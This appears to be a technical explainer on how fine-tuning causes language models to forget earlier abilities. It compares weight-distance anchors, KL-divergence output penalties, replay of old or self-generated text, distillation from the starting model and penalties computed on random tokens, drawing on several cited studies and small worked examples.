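Suppose a layer has two inputs and base weights of (1, 1). The average squared value is 4 for the first input and 0.1 for the second. Adding 1 to the first weight therefore gives an average squared change in the output of 4, while adding 1 to the second gives only 0.1. Both changes move the weights a distance of 1, so a penalty that applies equally to both weights is the same for each change, although the first produces 40 times the average squared change in the output.

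However, the ranking depends on the inputs. If an older ability mostly uses the second direction, so that its inputs have an average square of 0.1 along the first direction and 4 along the second, the second change does 40 times as much damage to that ability as the first. Measuring a change in outputs therefore requires choosing inputs, while measuring the distance between weights does not.

Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018), in *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space*, trained a small image classifier from random weights and measured how far its weights and its predictions moved. A given change in the weights altered the predictions much more early in training than late. Between successive passes through the data, the two distances were negatively correlated for most of training. Distance from the starting weights, which is what an anchor limits, was a better guide because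 it rose with the change in predictions, although the exact relationship shifted during training.

### Which measure predicts forgetting?

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, looked for a measurement that predicts how much a model forgets. They first compared ordinary fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and learns from the ones that earn a reward. They trained dozens of versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and software tools, and a seven-billion-weight robot-control model on picking up a can. At similar accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning left the old abilities nearly intact, while fine-tuning damaged them.

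To find out why, Shenfeld and colleagues switched to a problem small enough for hundreds of training runs. They first trained a three-layer network with about half a million weights on 500 pictures of handwritten digits and 500 of clothing. For the digits, the network only had to tell even from odd, so any even digit was a correct answer to a picture of a 4. They then trained it further on digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing.

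This task has many equally good solutions. A network can answer 0 for every even digit, or spread its answers over all five even digits as the pretrained one did. Both are always right, but the first changes the output probabilities far more. KL divergence measures that change. For one input, it is

Σ p_base(y) × log(p_base(y) / p_new(y))

where the sum runs over the possible answers y. If the base gives two answers 50% each and the updated model gives them 60% and 40%, the divergence is 0.02. At 90% and 10%, it is 0.51.

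The table shows how well a quadratic function of each measure fits forgetting. An R² of 1 would be a perfect fit.

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence from the base, on the new task | 0.96 |
| KL divergence with the two models swapped | 0.93 |
| Total variation between output probabilities | 0.80 |
| L2 distance between output probabilities | 0.56 |
| Weight change, L1 (sum of absolute changes) | 0.34 |
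| Weight change, Fisher-weighted | 0.58 |
| Weight change, spectral norm (largest singular value) | 0.58 |
| Change in internal activations | 0.52 to 0.55 |

No measure of weight change performs nearly as well as KL divergence, even with Fisher weights computed on the old task's inputs. But L2 distance between the outputs does no better than the best weight measures, so how outputs are compared also matters. The table leaves out the unweighted squared distance that most anchors penalise. And because the fits combine runs from reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, a measure could do badly here and still rank the runs of a single method well.

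A further experiment suggests that the KL divergence itself affects forgetting. For each digit picture, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the fully correct set of probabilities closest to the base model's, then fine-tuned the network on labels drawn from it. This caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. So ordinary fine-tuning can preserve old abilities well if its training answers require little change in the model's outputs.

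There is less evidence from large models. Across the language-model runs, KL divergence had an R² of 0.71, but the table's comparison with weight distance comes only from the small network. Shenfeld and colleagues also say they cannot yet explain why a larger shift on the new task damages other abilities more.

### Mixed results on larger models

In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) checked the finding on instruction-tuned models with seven and eight billion weights. They used several fine-tuning methods to train the models on 5,000 invented news passages or 3,226 biomedical documents. They then correlated KL divergence on the training text with forgetting on IFEval, the instruction-following test, and on hard mathematics problems. A positive correlation means that a larger divergence went with more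 forgetting.

| Model | Documents | Instruction following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | News | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Biomedical | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | News | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

KL divergence was a moderately good predictor for the news passages, but its correlation had the wrong sign in three of the four biomedical comparisons. Each correlation is based on only six points, and none reaches the size of about 0.81 needed to pass the usual 5% significance test with so few. The results therefore cast doubt on a general law without refuting it. They also don't favour weight distance, because Padmanabhan and colleagues did not include it in the comparison.

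Models that move further from their starting weights do sometimes forget more. *RAFT* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that left SmolLM3-3B 12.6% closer to its instruction-tuned starting weights than ordinary fine-tuning did, and better at following instructions. But this compares only two training methods, and the paper notes that distance is not the only factor. Earlier experiments with ORBIT and with different learning rates also suggested that distance correlates with forgetting more closely within one training recipe than across recipes.

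### Closer behaviour with less similar weights

Calibrating a merged model can bring its behaviour closer to an expert's while making its task vector less similar to the expert's. *FEATCAL* measures both with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. On pictures of cars, calibration after task arithmetic raised the similarity between the merged model's final features and the expert's from 0.60 to 0.84. But on all eight image tasks, the calibrated model's task vector became less similar to the expert's.

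The earlier two-input layer shows how this can happen. Its merged weights, (1.6, 2.2), are the base plus 0.3 of the expert's task vector, (2, 4), so their task vector points in the same direction as the expert's. Calibrating on inputs of (2, 0) and (−2, 0), with λ = 1 and the merged weights as the anchor, changes the weights to (2.72, 2.2). The output on (2, 0) rises from 3.2 to 5.44, much nearer the expert's 6. But only the first weight has changed, so the task vector's similarity to the expert's falls from 1 to 0.88.

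In this example, the distance to the expert's weights, (3, 5), still falls, from 3.13 to 2.81. *FEATCAL*'s finding shows that models can behave similarly without having similar task vectors. It doesn't show that distance was also misleading, because *FEATCAL* compares only the directions of the task vectors.

### Holding the outputs in place

If the goal is to preserve behaviour, a developer can penalise changes in the outputs directly:

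total cost = E(W) + β × average KL divergence from the base model's outputs

The average is over a chosen set of inputs, and β sets the strength of the penalty. *CFA* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that for small weight changes, this penalty is nearly the same as elastic weight consolidation with importances computed on those inputs. The two differ once the weights move further. In the paper's 600-step runs, the approximation behind elastic weight consolidation became unreliable within about 120 steps. An output penalty avoids this problem because it compares the two models' actual outputs at every step.

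Benjamin and colleagues tried an early version of this idea, using squared differences instead of KL divergence. Their network learned eight digit-recognition tasks in a row, each with the pixels shuffled differently. They stored 1,024 old pictures with the network's original outputs and penalised changes to those outputs. This preserved performance on the first task better than retraining on the same pictures or using elastic weight consolidation, but not as well as synaptic intelligence, which also weights parameters by importance.

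### Penalties on the new task's inputs

The most convenient inputs for an output penalty are those of the new task, because training already runs the model on them, but they can leave some weights unconstrained. The two-input layer shows this when the penalty applies to squared changes in its output on its training inputs, (2, 0) and (−2, 0). With β = 0.25, the first weight becomes 2.6, the same as with a base anchor at λ = 1. But the second weight has no effect on the training objective, so the penalty does not hold it at its base value.

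Such a penalty also resists change on the inputs where the new task requires it. Padmanabhan and colleagues added one to ordinary fine-tuning on the news passages, with mixed results. Qwen2.5-7B's mathematics score fell from 49.9 to 27.6 with the penalty and to 24.5 without it. With the penalty, Qwen2.5-3B kept nearly all its mathematical ability but scored only 37.4 on the new facts, compared with 44.6 without it. Llama-3.1-8B's instruction following was slightly worse with the penalty than without it. They used only one penalty strength and chose the learning rate based on how well the models learned the new facts, so better settings might exist.

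The KL penalty also seems to explain little of reinforcement learning's advantage. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) ran reinforcement learning with and without that penalty, computed on the task's prompts. The balance between learning and forgetting was similar either way, except when Llama models were trained on instruction following. They attribute the advantage mainly to the model learning from its own current answers.

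Kumar and colleagues found that a penalty on task prompts can still leave large losses on other benchmarks. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-VL, a family of models that handle text and pictures, on navigation, medical images or puzzles, then tested the models on ten other benchmarks. Without a penalty, one run lost 67% of its score on one benchmark. With the penalty, the largest loss was still 36%. These losses often didn't show up in average scores because other benchmarks improved in the same runs.

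### Replaying old text

Replay adds old examples to the training data. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, explain why this can be necessary, using a model whose outputs are a mixture of old and new behaviour. The old behaviour has a share s of the total probability and never produces the same outputs as the new. In ordinary training on new data alone, this share adds log(1/(1 − s)) to the loss. The added loss is 0.69 when s is one half and zero when s is zero, so the loss is lowest when the old behaviour is gone entirely, however well the model had learned it. If a tenth of the training examples are old, the loss is lowest when s is one tenth.

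Real prompts usually indicate which behaviour is wanted, so old and new abilities probably compete less directly than in this mixture. But the calculation shows that training on new data alone does not penalise the model for losing an ability that the data never use.

The original training text is often unavailable for replay, and *Forgetting in Language Models* tests two replacements. The researchers taught Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. They replayed either another model's public pretraining data or text that Llama had generated before the update. To get that text, they prompted Llama with only the token that marks the start of a document, and it produced text such as the opening of a medical abstract or a piece of Python code.

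A KL penalty on either kind of text removed almost all the forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge. But training the model to predict the next word of the other model's data made forgetting worse, possibly because Llama then had to learn another new body of text, whereas the KL penalty only discouraged changes to its existing predictions.

Replay is also limited by the model's capacity, however good the replay data's coverage. The same researchers pretrained a model with six million weights on 100 billion tokens, which left it with almost no spare capacity. It could then learn Spanish only by getting worse at English, and changing the strength of the penalty only traded performance in one language for performance in the other. A weight anchor presumably can't avoid this trade-off either.

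### Real examples or random ones

Even real replay data protect only the abilities they represent. Kumar and colleagues built a set of real examples covering five kinds of ability and penalised changes to the model's outputs on them. After training on navigation, the smallest Qwen3-VL model could still read text in pictures, which the set covered, but got worse at answering questions about diagrams, which the set left out. Its largest loss across six additional benchmarks was 29.9%.

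Their own method, CFA, uses random text instead. Before training, the base model processes 1,280 sequences of 2,048 random tokens. At each position, the researchers take the lists of numbers that represent the possible next tokens inside the model, average them weighted by each token's predicted probability, and record the result. During training, they penalise the updated model when its averages move away from the recorded ones. Although the sequences are meaningless, the researchers can still use them to detect changes in the model's responses.

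This kept the largest loss on the original ten benchmarks to 9.1% across three model sizes and three training domains, and the largest loss on the six additional benchmarks was 7.4%. With 320 sequences, random text protected the model less well than the real examples did, but with 640 it matched them. Kumar and colleagues also show that random inputs cannot resolve a direct conflict between the new task and a closely related old ability.

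### Distillation from the starting model

In distillation, one model learns to reproduce another's output probabilities. Padmanabhan and colleagues use a frozen copy of the starting model as the teacher, so they don't need a separate penalty. The teacher is given a sentence along with all the earlier sentences in the document, and it outputs probabilities for each word of that sentence. The model being updated is given only the sentence and has to match those probabilities. To do this well, it must store information from the earlier sentences in its weights.

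On the news passages, distillation raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on the new facts from 15.5 to 44.2. Its instruction-following score fell by 3.0 points and its mathematics score by 5.5. Ordinary fine-tuning, with a learning rate chosen under the same limit on forgetting, lowered those two scores by similar amounts but reached only 36.3 on the new facts. In this case, distillation mainly let the model learn more for a similar amount of forgetting.

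### What each method needs

| Method | Data beyond the new task | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Weight penalty toward the base | None | Store the base weights and compare them at each step |
| KL penalty on task inputs | None | Run the base model on every batch |
| Distillation from the starting model | None | Run the frozen teacher on every document |
| KL penalty on replayed text | Old, substitute or self-generated text | Run both models on the replayed text |
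| Output penalty on random tokens | None | Run the base model once, then the updated model on random text at each step |

A weight penalty needs the least computation. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, CFA made each step about 11% slower, compared with 37% for the KL penalty on task prompts. CFA also doesn't need the base model in memory after the outputs are recorded.

In *Forgetting in Language Models*, replay batches are usually a quarter the size of the task batches. If a training pass takes about three times as much computation as running the model, replay increases the total computation by roughly a third. Generating replay text with the model itself also takes time, but a developer can reuse the text for later updates to the same model.

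### The case for weight anchors

For a single linear layer, a weight anchor is itself an output penalty on a particular set of inputs. If the inputs x have an average square of 1 in every direction and their entries are uncorrelated, then

average of ‖(W − W_base)x‖² = ‖W − W_base‖²

The ordinary penalty therefore constrains the layer's response to every input a little, including inputs that nobody collected. It also guarantees that if the distance between the weights is 0.1, the output for an input of length 1 changes by at most 0.1. In a deep network, later layers can amplify this change, so the guarantee soon becomes too loose to be useful.

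Old abilities don't use all directions equally, so *Fora* (2026) instead protects the directions that unlabelled examples of an ability activate. It reports that this preserved old abilities better in three settings than protecting the directions in which the pretrained weights are large. Fora's method needs examples of each ability, so it suits a developer who knows what the model must keep.

Penalising output changes on random tokens lies between the two approaches. It needs no old data, but the tokens pass through the whole network, so the penalty reflects how changes in different layers combine. Kumar and colleagues tested this on a small network that had learned to recognise clothing and then trained on digits. Without protection, training on digits cut its accuracy on clothing from 88.7% to 16.7%. The best of twelve alternatives, which included several optimisers and an L2 weight penalty,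 kept it at only about 48% to 54%. Penalising output changes on random inputs kept it at 86.4%, almost the same as replaying real clothing pictures.

That is a poor result for weight penalties, but it comes from a very small network. In the Qwen3-VL experiments, Kumar and colleagues tested elastic weight consolidation and a penalty on movement between successive stages of training, and each method lost more than 60% on at least one benchmark. They did not test a plain penalty on distance from the base model's weights.

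For merged models, a developer could combine both kinds of anchor without gradient training. *FEATCAL*'s formula already sums the targets from several experts, so the base model could be added as another expert, with a sample of general text as its inputs. The calibration would then pull the merged model's responses to that text toward the base model's, and the weight anchor would determine the response in directions that neither the text nor the task examples cover.
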